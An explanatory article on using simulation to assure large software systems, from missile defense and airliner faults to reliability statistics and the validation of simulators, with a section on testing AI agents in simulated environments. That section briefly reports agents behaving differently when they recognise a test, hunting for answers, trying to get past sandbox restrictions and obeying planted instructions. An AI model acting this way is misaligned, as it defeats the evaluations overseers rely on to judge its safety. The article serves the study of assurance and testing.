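# Simulation-based assurance of very large software systems and its limits for AI agents

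## What simulation-based assurance is

Simulation-based assurance means using simulated environments to justify confidence in a system that its makers cannot try out under the worst conditions it may face. A simulated environment stands in for the real one and responds to the system under test. Aerospace and defense engineers have worked this way for decades, and AI developers now do something similar with software agents.

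Testing the missile defenses of the United States requires simulation because nobody can stage the battle in which seven weapon systems, a large set of radars and satellites, and the command network that joins them would all have to work. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the parts, simulates much of that battle, and the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reviews the results each year. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E's review for fiscal year 2025, found that the homeland defenses have shown they can stop a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures. It also found too little variety in the tests and simulations, which covered only some of the jamming, debris and raid sizes that a real attack could bring. The agency had been building a digital simulation of the whole system but withdrew the money in fiscal 2024. DOT&E concluded that nobody can fully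 assess how effective the system is without such a tool.

### Assurance, testing and performance

Assurance means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe that a system will cause a stated harm no more often than a stated rate. For airliners, the harm is a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing, and the rate is about one per billion flight hours. Engineers normally set out the reasons and evidence in a document called an assurance case, which splits a top claim about the system into smaller claims and ties each of those by argument to observations, measurements or experiments (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

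Testing supplies some of that evidence: engineers run the system on chosen inputs and watch what it does. No feasible amount of testing can by itself establish a rate as low as one failure per billion hours, so the case also relies on verification, which checks the specifications against the requirements and the code against the specifications. Even perfect verification, which is possible in principle, would not show that the requirements are right, because they rest on assumptions about the system's environment. Bloomfield and Rushby regard stating those assumptions as often the most fault-prone part of the whole job. Validation checks that the requirements do keep the system safe in its environment. A simulator can help with validation, but only to the extent that its model of the environment is accurate.

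Performance measurement instead shows how well the system does its job on average. An interceptor's hit rate is a performance measure, and it gives no upper bound on how often the same battery might fire at a friendly aircraft.

### Why large software resists exhaustive testing

If a program were small enough, engineers could skip most of this and test every case. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why they cannot test every case in a large program. Parnas wrote the essays in it when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel, and they also argue that nobody could trust missile-defense software that had never had a realistic test.

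In older kinds of engineering, continuous functions describe a beam or an analog circuit within its working range. A small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can learn something about nearby loads from a test at one load. They can't assume this of software. A program that compares a measurement with a threshold may label an object a decoy at one reading and a warhead at the next, so engineers can't use even a thousand correct answers on one side of the threshold to predict whether the program will be correct on the other.

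Large software systems also have too many possible states to test them all. A program whose behaviour depends on one hundred yes-or-no values has 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about forty trillion years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but a chip largely repeats a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, while software has little such repetition.

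Dividing a program into modules helps because a programmer can analyse each one separately. Surprises then come from interactions between modules, and Parnas expected more of them where different groups can change their own parts independently. American missile defense is divided among such groups. The Army runs Patriot, the Navy runs the ship radars, the Space Force operates several of the sensors, and the Missile Defense Agency has to make everything work together. DOT&E reports that the agency held a rehearsal before its latest ground-test campaign and found many integration problems that would otherwise have surfaced during the formal tests.

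### From all-software simulation to live trials

No single test can reproduce the battle, so engineers use several kinds of test, each of which replaces some simulated element with a real one. The table shows the main steps, with examples that DOT&E lists for fiscal 2025.

| Kind of test | What is real | What is still simulated | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-software simulation | At most the system's own code | Everything physical | September 2025 runs of a ship-based defense against selected ballistic and hypersonic missiles |
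| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Computers or devices, and so their timing | The attack and the signals it produces | April 2025 test of how the THAAD interceptor system works with others |
| Ground test with fielded equipment | Equipment and communication links in service | The attack | October 2024 test across the northern and Indo-Pacific commands |
| Live tracking, simulated intercept | A target in flight, the radar, the atmosphere | The interceptor's flight and impact | June 2025 tracking of a long-range missile target by a new radar |
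| Live intercept | Target, radar and interceptor | The enemy's choices | December 2024 intercept from Guam |

BMDO's *BMD Test Philosophy*, a 1998 briefing from the agency's predecessor, has much the same progression, with measurement facilities and integration laboratories in between. The plan was to learn mostly from models and ground tests, and to use flight tests for verification.

Realistic live trials are expensive and slow, so there are few of them. The agency conducted six of the nine flight tests it had planned for 2022, according to HSToday's report on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Live trials can also be unrealistic. DOT&E complains that the agency often designs flights to demonstrate one new capability, with less attention to what an attack would look like. Without measurements from realistic intercepts, engineers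 have little to check a simulator against before accreditation, the official decision that it is credible enough for one stated use. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency was testing the next homeland interceptor with simulations that do not fully represent how the military will use it.

Combat has recently filled part of the gap for the regional defenses. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024 and attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. Collins (2026), the director whose agency develops the network, told Congress that it was performing exactly as intended. DOT&E was more cautious, writing that Patriot had shown "some capability" against a salvo at a base in Qatar and noting that it had no access to the Army's data on Patriot. The homeland defenses have not been tested in combat.

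### Shocks, faults and coverage

Someone has to choose the conditions for every kind of test. Recent airliner incidents help define the terms because they involve rare events that onboard computers handled badly.

An environmental shock is a sudden, infrequent change in conditions outside the software, such as a radiation burst, jamming, sensor loss or the failure of an outside service. On 11 November 2025 a solar eruption raised radiation at airliner altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, the Belgian solar-monitoring centre. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and at the peak the estimated rate reached about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte.

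The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in real use. For an airliner, it would give the share of flying hours spent at cruising altitude, on polar routes, in icing or during a solar storm. Scenario coverage is the share of those real conditions, weighted by probability, that the tests represent. Ground monitors have registered only 77 storms of the November type since the 1940s, and even if each had lasted a whole day, they would cover about 0.25 per cent of that time. Because of this weighting, a test campaign that ignored them could still have scenario coverage above 99 per cent.

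Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of an error, failure or corrupted input. Engineers use it to test how a system responds to events that rarely happen on their own. The fault model is the list of faults a test injects, with their timing, location and assumed frequency. A simple fault model for radiation is "one stored value becomes corrupt at a random moment in cruise". *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how programmers protected the Airbus A380's landing-gear software against this fault by keeping three copies of every critical value, so that two good copies could repair a bad one. Larger systems apply the same idea to whole computers and have them vote.

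Fault-handling coverage measures how well such a defense works. It is the probability that a system tolerates a fault, given that the fault occurs. If faults arrive at a rate of λ per hour and the system tolerates a fraction c of them, untolerated faults arrive at a rate of λ(1 − c). A shock raises λ, and by bringing faults closer together it may also lower c, since voting among three computers requires two of them to still be healthy.

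Qantas Flight 72 shows that a system with high coverage can still fail on a particular pattern of faults. The Airbus A330 had three units measuring its angle to the airflow. According to FlightGlobal, when their readings disagreed, the flight computer held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. On 7 October 2008, one unit produced false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The second arrived as the hold ended, and the computers pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. *In-flight upset*, the report by the Australian investigator ATSB, describes the algorithm as generally very effective and lists no other known pitch-down of this kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That record is reassuring about the overall risk but does not measure coverage, because it depends on both how often spikes occur and how often the computers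 handle them. A fault model with only single spikes, or with pairs at other intervals, would have missed the flaw. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm (ATSB, 2011).

In a more recent and less settled case, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise on 30 October 2025, injuring 22 people by Daniels's count. Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydromechanical parts, and ruled out all of them except a radiation-induced bit flip. There was no solar particle storm that day, so SIDC thinks an ordinary cosmic ray is more likely. This method can miss a cause that isn't on the list, and the American investigation was still open in May 2026. But Airbus found that a recent software release had made one flight-control computer susceptible to bit flips, and airlines went back to the previous version.

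### AI agents and their simulated environments

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. Most run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and act through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to do things like run a search, a command or a database query. An agent with access to somebody's email can delete the wrong messages or forward a confidential file, and this can happen during a test if the test uses a live account. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives cost, privacy and the difficulty of repeating a real situation as further reasons to build simulated environments.

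Some of these environments are working mock websites. Others are sandboxed computers, where the agent types commands into a real operating system that is isolated to contain its mistakes. These come closest to a hardware-in-the-loop test. Developers also use a second language model to simulate the user, and often give it private information that the agent has to ask for. In some environments, a language model also simulates the tools by generating the reply to each tool call.

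In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to build imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, each with its own database. They compared the imitations' replies with replies recorded from real accounts and found eleven recurring classes of bug in the imitations. In one task, the agent is emailed a request for customer data and has to notice in Slack that a legal hold applies. Afterwards, a program compares the databases with their earlier state and scores the changes. With the same supporting software, the five best models completed 53 to 63 per cent of the ordinary tasks and had unsafe-action rates of 7 to 23 per cent. Ranking the models by task completion gave a different order from ranking them by unsafe-action rate, so how well a model performed did not show how safely it acted.

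Environments in which a model writes the tool responses are much cheaper to build, but easier to get wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the exact state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the resulting state. The models got the state right at least 99 per cent of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it changed something. The low figures may be somewhat harsh, because the models worked without extended reasoning and some errors were unavoidable, such as failing to predict a clock reading. For four of the models, when a call made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, its reply was still entirely correct at least half the time. This is more worrying, because an agent would see confirmation of a change that the simulator had recorded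 wrongly.

Simulations can also reproduce errors poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real ones from Lark, a workplace application. Simulated tools written from the documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server gives specific codes. This difference matters when testing how an agent recovers from failure.

### How agents differ from conventional software

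The methods described so far were developed for software that does the same thing when given the same inputs at the same moments, but agents often behave differently from run to run under those conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with flight software, which regulators require to be deterministic, and measure agents' consistency by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)^2. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and only 0.64 at a success rate of 90 per cent. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved far less than average success. One pass in a scenario is therefore a single sample from a distribution, so testers need to run every scenario many times. A model-written environment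 adds further variation. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes how the same tool call in the same state can return different answers, and its method stores earlier replies to limit this.

Agents also lack a complete specification. Engineers can verify a flight-control program against a written specification. A language model learns its behaviour in training, and a user may tell it only to "sort out my inbox" and leave unsaid nearly everything they would object to. Conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for language models and similar systems. They prefer to surround such systems with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. Test designers have to write the missing specification themselves. The safety tasks in ClawsBench cover five kinds of harm, including leaking confidential data and obeying instructions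 planted in a document, but agents aren't penalised for harms that no task's author thought of.

Finally, an agent can reason about its surroundings, whereas a flight computer processes simulated sensor readings exactly as it would real ones. An agent may recognise from file names, dates and error messages that it is being tested and behave differently, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also look for the answers. Li and colleagues denied the agents in ClawsBench permission to open the task files, and still recorded attempts to get past the sandbox's restrictions.

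## What failure-free simulated runs can prove

In the 1980s, American computer scientists argued over whether simulation could replace a realistic test. President Reagan had asked scientists in 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to pursue this. The dispute became public in 1985, when Parnas published essays concluding that nobody could trust SDI's software.

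### Parnas's argument and the replies

Nobody could know before the battle what targets the software would face. Programmers have to build assumptions about enemy missiles into software that aims weapons, because those assumptions determine how often it samples the sensors, how it filters noise and how it tells a warhead from a decoy. An enemy could change some of the missiles' characteristics on the day of the battle, and Parnas expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

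No one could predict which parts of the defense would survive, either, because the attacker would try to destroy or jam them. Engineers do build software that keeps working after it loses components, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile attack would meet none of those conditions.

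Nobody could test the system realistically before the war, either. Even minor changes to military aircraft software go through ground tests and then flights that closely approximate battle, and bugs still turn up in combat. Parnas knew of no large software system that had entered service without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

Finally, there would be no time to repair the software during a missile attack, which might be over in half an hour. Military software becomes reliable because people correct it in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Parnas thought mathematical proof could not replace these corrections, because nobody knew enough about the attack to write a trustworthy specification to check the program against.

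Officials answered that simulation would provide the missing test. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded that existing programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but was convinced that computer simulation could make realistic testing possible. Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, writes that the Eastport group, which advised the programme, held a similar position. The group wanted simulators that could model both the defense and its possible attackers, with real components replacing simulated ones as they became available.

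John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further in the draft replies collected as *Computing for SDI* (1985), proposing simulated environments "even more demanding than the real world is expected to be" and computer-checked proofs for parts of the program. His precedent was AT&T's telephone-switching software, which was about as long as the planned missile-defense program and worked when engineers turned it on, although they had never tested it end to end. Another draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), adds that no principle of computer science rules out ten million, or a hundred million, correct lines of code.

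Simulation partly answers the points about testing and repair because programmers can use it to find and fix faults before the war, but only faults that the simulator can trigger. Testers can also remove sensors and links at random to see how the software performs, but they can't know how likely each combination of losses is when an enemy chooses what to attack.

Simulation does not help with unknown targets. The people who write the simulator and the people who write the defense software both have to guess what the decoys will look like, and if they make the same wrong guess, the software will pass every run. A more demanding simulation doesn't solve this either. It works for a quantity such as the number of incoming missiles, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually fails on specific, non-obvious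 combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. They also mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' down-time a year until a large outage in January 1990, but that record came from a network that carried real calls every day and that engineers could repair.

McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids reliable large programs. This is compatible with Parnas's conclusion, which was about what anyone could know. McCarthy also observed that a defense can deter an attack without being perfect, which lowers the reliability it needs. What simulation can establish therefore depends on the failure probability someone wants to claim.

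### The limit after n clean runs

Suppose engineers run a system n times, draw the conditions of each run independently from the operational profile, and see no failures. If the system fails in a single run with probability p, the chance of n successes is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

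The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore give a limit of about 0.003. A system with a higher failure probability than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests, but this does not mean that p is below 0.003 with 95 per cent probability. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

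The same formula applies to hours of continuous operation. To show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, engineers need roughly 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of such a system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

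Faster testing helps most with systems that rarely receive an input. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing, while a flight controller that receives ten a second would still need the full 1.14 million years. Another approach is to extrapolate reliability from the rate at which a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. When researchers fitted such a trend to six experimental programs, the last bug that programmers had to remove would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

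Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But confirming that the failures are independent requires measuring very rare events. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

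### Adding evidence from before the tests

Bayesian statistics can include what engineers know before testing begins, which the 3/n limit leaves out. An assessor assigns a prior probability to each possible failure rate, based on the design, the development process or similar systems, and updates those probabilities after the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a failure-free run gives little help to an assessor who starts with no information. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance that the system survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Strong prior beliefs can raise those odds, but nearly all of the confidence then comes from the beliefs rather than the test. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for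 only a thousand must more or less believe, before testing, that the system will last a million.

A good development record doesn't justify strong confidence that the next system will be ultra-reliable. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Civil aviation avoids this calculation because its software guidance sets no numerical failure rate for programs and relies on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators were requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not demonstrate it.

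*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses the difficulty of choosing a prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that least supports the final claim.

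*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how an assessor's prior confidence changes the number of miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to demonstrate its safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers. The paper then assumes that the car's makers aimed for a death rate one hundred times lower than the human one. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that they succeeded, but rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident.

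The least favourable prior puts all of the assessor's doubt at about the human rate, where exposing a bad system takes the most test miles. To raise confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, the miles have to improve the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of only 2.1. To reach 95 per cent from 10 per cent confidence, or odds of 1:9, they have to improve the odds 171-fold.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same approach to explain how airliners can be acceptably safe even though nobody has tested them for a billion hours. If conventional assurance leaves a 5 per cent chance that the system contains any dangerous fault, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Manufacturers can apply this reasoning in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing could support the 100,000 hours that a small fleet might fly in its first year, and that year's experience could support the next year's flying.

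This depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. For conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding why the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with AI components may not justify such confidence. Zhao and colleagues accept failure-free simulation as one source of prior confidence, but an assessor who uses it must consider how well the simulator represents the world.

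### When the simulator omits part of the world

Completing enough runs is easier than it was in 1993. A thousand machines, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days, and importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs needed. Looking back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast emulators had made very long tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the test set-up is faithful and detects failures correctly.

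A small extension of the 3/n limit shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of real conditions, weighted by probability, that never appear in the simulator, so that scenario coverage is 1 − u. Assume for now that the simulator reproduces everything else correctly and in the right proportions. After n clean runs, the failure probability in the covered conditions is at most about 3/n. The runs provide no information about the missing conditions, where the system might fail every time. So, with 95 per cent confidence:

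real failure probability ≤ (1 − u) · 3/n + u

With 3 million clean runs and u = 0.001, the first term is about 0.000001 and the second is 0.001. The total is 0.001001, roughly a thousand times the limit that a perfect simulator would give.

| Failure-free runs | Limit with a perfect simulator | Limit when u = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
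| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.001000001 |

Increasing the number of runs from 3 million to 3 billion lowers the limit by only 0.1%. Most of the benefit comes in the first few tens of thousands of runs, and after that engineers gain more by adding missing conditions to the simulator.

The formula deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that the system always fails in a missing condition. Littlewood and Strigini describe handling any doubtful assumption in the same way, by estimating the probability that it holds and supposing that the system fails whenever it doesn't. If engineers can show that the system fails in at most a fraction q of the missing conditions, the last term shrinks from u to uq. They need evidence from live trials, analysis or some other source to show this, because the simulator contains no such conditions.

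They also need outside evidence for u. Suppose observers record m real situations at random and find that the simulator represents all of them. By the 3/n rule, u is then at most 3/m, so they need about 3,000 observations to show that u is at most 0.001, and about 3 billion to show that it is at most one in a billion. (If both limits have 95 per cent confidence, the combined claim has at least 90 per cent.) Simulation reduces the number of real trials of the system, but claiming a very low failure probability still requires an enormous number of observations of the world. In missile defense, even that many past observations put no limit on u if an enemy can find out which decoys the simulator omits and use those.

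The simulator may also distort the conditions it does cover, in two ways. It may get their frequencies wrong. If some conditions are up to r times as common in reality as in the simulator, the term 3/n becomes 3r/n, and engineers can compensate with more runs. It may also respond wrongly, so that a system passes in simulation where it would fail in reality. Let d be the average amount by which the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one across the covered conditions. The limit becomes:

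(1 − u) · (3r/n + d) + u

With 3 million runs, u = 0.001, r = 10 and d = 0.0005, the upper bound on the probability of failure in real use is about 0.0015. More runs would not reduce u or d. Engineers can estimate d only by comparing simulated and real results. Without some limit on d, failure-free runs support no numerical claim about real use.

### Whether tests of AI agents meet the assumptions

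The calculation also requires independent runs, a fixed version of the system, a stable operational profile and a reliable way of recognising failure, all of which are harder to achieve with AI agents.

If testers write 1,000 scenarios and run an agent 3,000 times on each, they have 3 million runs but only 1,000 draws from the operational profile. If the agent does much the same thing each time it meets a given scenario, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, rather than the one in a million that 3 million independent draws would give. Repeated runs can still reveal rare behaviour within a scenario, but they provide no information about scenarios that nobody wrote.

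*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this problem with two probabilities. The first, x, is the chance that a run fails, and the second is the chance that a run fails if the one before it failed. When the two are equal, the runs are independent and the chance of n successes is (1 − x)^n, as before. When a failure is certain to follow a failure, all the runs succeed or fail together. The chance of n successes is then 1 − x, the same as for a single run, so a million clean runs are no stronger evidence than one.

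*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists reasons why failures may cluster. The inputs that cause failure may lie close together, conditions may become steadily more stressful, or an early failure may corrupt the program's internal state. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry a mistake forward in the same way, so testers should reset its memory and surroundings between runs unless real users would leave them in place.

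The companion paper also shows that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long series of successes eventually lowers it further. For example, a million clean runs could be explained in two ways. If runs fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of seeing no failures is 37 per cent. If all runs succeed or fail together, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, the probability is 99 per cent. The clean record therefore favours the second explanation, under which the system is less reliable.

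A version stays fixed only until the developer updates it. The old evidence then loses some of its value, because a change that removes one fault can introduce another. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving is needed after an update to a self-driving car whose old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong prior belief in the design applied directly only to the old version. Developers can change an agent by replacing its language model, rewriting its instructions or connecting a new tool, and they seldom have a good basis for 99 per cent confidence that the change did no harm.

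The operational profile can change even if the agent stays the same. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a whole subsystem from Ariane 4 and tested it less because it had a good record. The rocket's first flight, in 1996, failed. Users may give an agent harder tasks once the easy ones go well, so a good record can itself change the profile. Attackers who plant instructions in documents or web pages pose the problem that Parnas saw in missile defense, because they look for whatever the tests left out.

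Testers also need to know when a run has failed. If their scoring method misses a random half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the runs set no limit on how often that kind occurs. A program that checks the database after an agent's run can confirm that the right records changed, but may overlook a confidential sentence in an otherwise correct email.

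Sometimes nobody can observe whether a decision was correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent refuses a request or stops to ask for permission. Salako and Muhammad also find that records which note a failure but not its type, such as a missed danger or a false alarm, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

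### Relying less on the AI component

If testing cannot establish that an AI component is safe enough, engineers can try to design the system so that safety depends less on that component. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to do this with simple guards, which check the AI component's actions and intervene when one would be unsafe. They call this the "dependability" approach and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" approach, in which engineers seek confidence in the AI component itself through better training, analysis and testing. They see a range of designs between the two.

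If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, an AI system can fly it while a conventional navigation program monitors its position and takes over if it is about to cross the boundary. The navigation program doesn't depend on why the AI system chose its course, so it can work in situations that no simulation included.

In the formula above, such a guard reduces q, the failure probability in the missing conditions. With 3 million clean runs, u = 0.001 and a guard that fails to prevent harm in one missing condition out of 10,000, the limit falls from about one in a thousand to 1.1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. The guard must be this reliable in the missing conditions themselves, so one that usually works but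 fails in the same unfamiliar situations as the AI system would lower the limit very little.

A guard for a software agent might block payments above a fixed amount or stop the agent from permanently deleting files. Ordinary code can enforce both rules without interpreting any text. It can't so easily detect whether an email reveals a secret, and a guard that uses a second language model for this is again hard to verify.

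Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the equivalent problem in self-driving cars, where a guard must locate other road users and may need machine learning to do so. A simple automatic brake is easier to verify, but it deals mainly with forward collisions and can brake abruptly. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but engineers don't know how to assure it to the same standard. They also can't assume that the failure rate of two different AI systems together is the product of their individual rates. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, both would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail on the same ones.

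One proposal is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. In a power station, one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, much more thoroughly assured, can shut it down. In a car, a separate AI safety system could handle most of the main system's mistakes, leaving a simple brake as the last resort. The AI safety system might not be reliable enough to support a strong safety claim by itself, but it would make the brake's crude interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

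## How defense and space programmes validate their simulators

Before they rely on a simulator, defense and space programmes put it through verification, validation and accreditation.

Verification checks that engineers built the simulator as specified. Validation measures how closely it matches the world for a particular purpose, and accreditation is the official decision that the match is close enough for that purpose. For example, a radar simulator passes verification if its code correctly solves the specified equation for echo strength. But if that equation ignores reflections from the sea, the simulator may match flights over desert and be badly wrong over water. An official could then accredit it for desert trials only.

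### From intended use to accreditation

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the current American procedure for validating weapon simulators. The procedure starts with the intended use, meaning the question the simulator will help answer and the conditions it has to cover. For operational tests, which examine how a weapon performs in realistic military use, the military's operational test agencies decide whether to accredit the simulator.

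The agency sets acceptance limits at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. If it waited until the comparison was finished, it could choose limits that the simulator happened to meet.

The simulator's managers then plan the comparison. They list the quantities they will compare, such as the distance at which a radar first detects a target, and the conditions they will vary. They must also list any influential conditions they will not vary, and state how much of the weapon's operating range the live data will cover. The live trials must match the simulated ones closely enough to compare directly. Engineers may not validate a simulator with data they used to build, tune or train it, because a good fit to those data is weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate under new conditions.

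Live trials are scarce, so it matters which quantities are compared. Suppose a simulator predicts a 90 per cent success rate and the real weapon succeeds in nine trials out of ten. The figures match, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the real rate runs from about 55 to 99.7 per cent. Measurements such as detection range or miss distance give more information per trial, because they can show an error in the simulator even when every trial succeeds. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends planning which combinations of conditions to test and using formal statistical tests to compare the live and simulated results.

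The Department of Defense also requires estimates of random error and of systematic error, such as a simulated missile that always turns slightly too tightly.

Where live data are unavailable, engineers can compare the simulator with a more detailed model, study how sensitive its results are to each assumption, or ask experts. They can also validate the parts separately, but models that work well alone may rest on incompatible assumptions. Older guidance from DOT&E therefore puts more weight on validating the integrated whole than every component. In some conditions, a lack of live data may rule out accreditation.

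### How NASA rates credibility

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the latest revision of NASA-STD-7009, covers similar topics for spacecraft. The agency developed the original version after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Analysts now rate five factors when they finish developing a simulator and six more when they use it to produce a result.

| Stage | Factor | Main question |
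| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Data pedigree | Can engineers trace the data behind the simulator to the real system? |
| Development | Verification | Did they build it correctly? |
| Development | Validation | Do its results match reference data, and how similar is the reference to the real system? |
| Development | Technical review | Who reviewed the work, how independently and in what depth? |
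| Development | Process management | How well did the team control its methods and versions? |
| Use | Use assessment | Does this use fall within the permitted ones? |
| Use | Input pedigree | Where did the inputs for these runs come from? |
| Use | Uncertainty | How uncertain is the result, and how did analysts estimate that? |
| Use | Robustness | Do small changes to the inputs alter the result much? |
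| Use | Technical review | Who reviewed this analysis? |
| Use | Process management | How well did the team control this use? |

Each factor has a suggested scale from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, level 1 requires a sound concept on paper. Level 2 requires some important results to match measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires all the important results to match measurements from the real system in a representative environment, across much of its operating range. Level 4 requires every result to match in the real operating environment, across the whole range. At levels 2 to 4, results from a more detailed simulator can replace the measurements if that simulator has reached the same level. A simulator of a full missile attack could not reach level 4 without measurements from a real war, because a more detailed simulator would need those measurements to reach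 level 4 too.

NASA's scale rates a simulation's results and the rigour of the work behind them against factors that affect credibility, but NASA (2010) stressed in a presentation on the original standard that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". Analysts are not supposed to combine the factor scores, so an excellent review can't make up for weak validation. Each programme, rather than NASA, sets its minimum scores and reports any shortfall to the people making the decision. In 2008, five of the agency's ten centres declined to endorse the draft standard.

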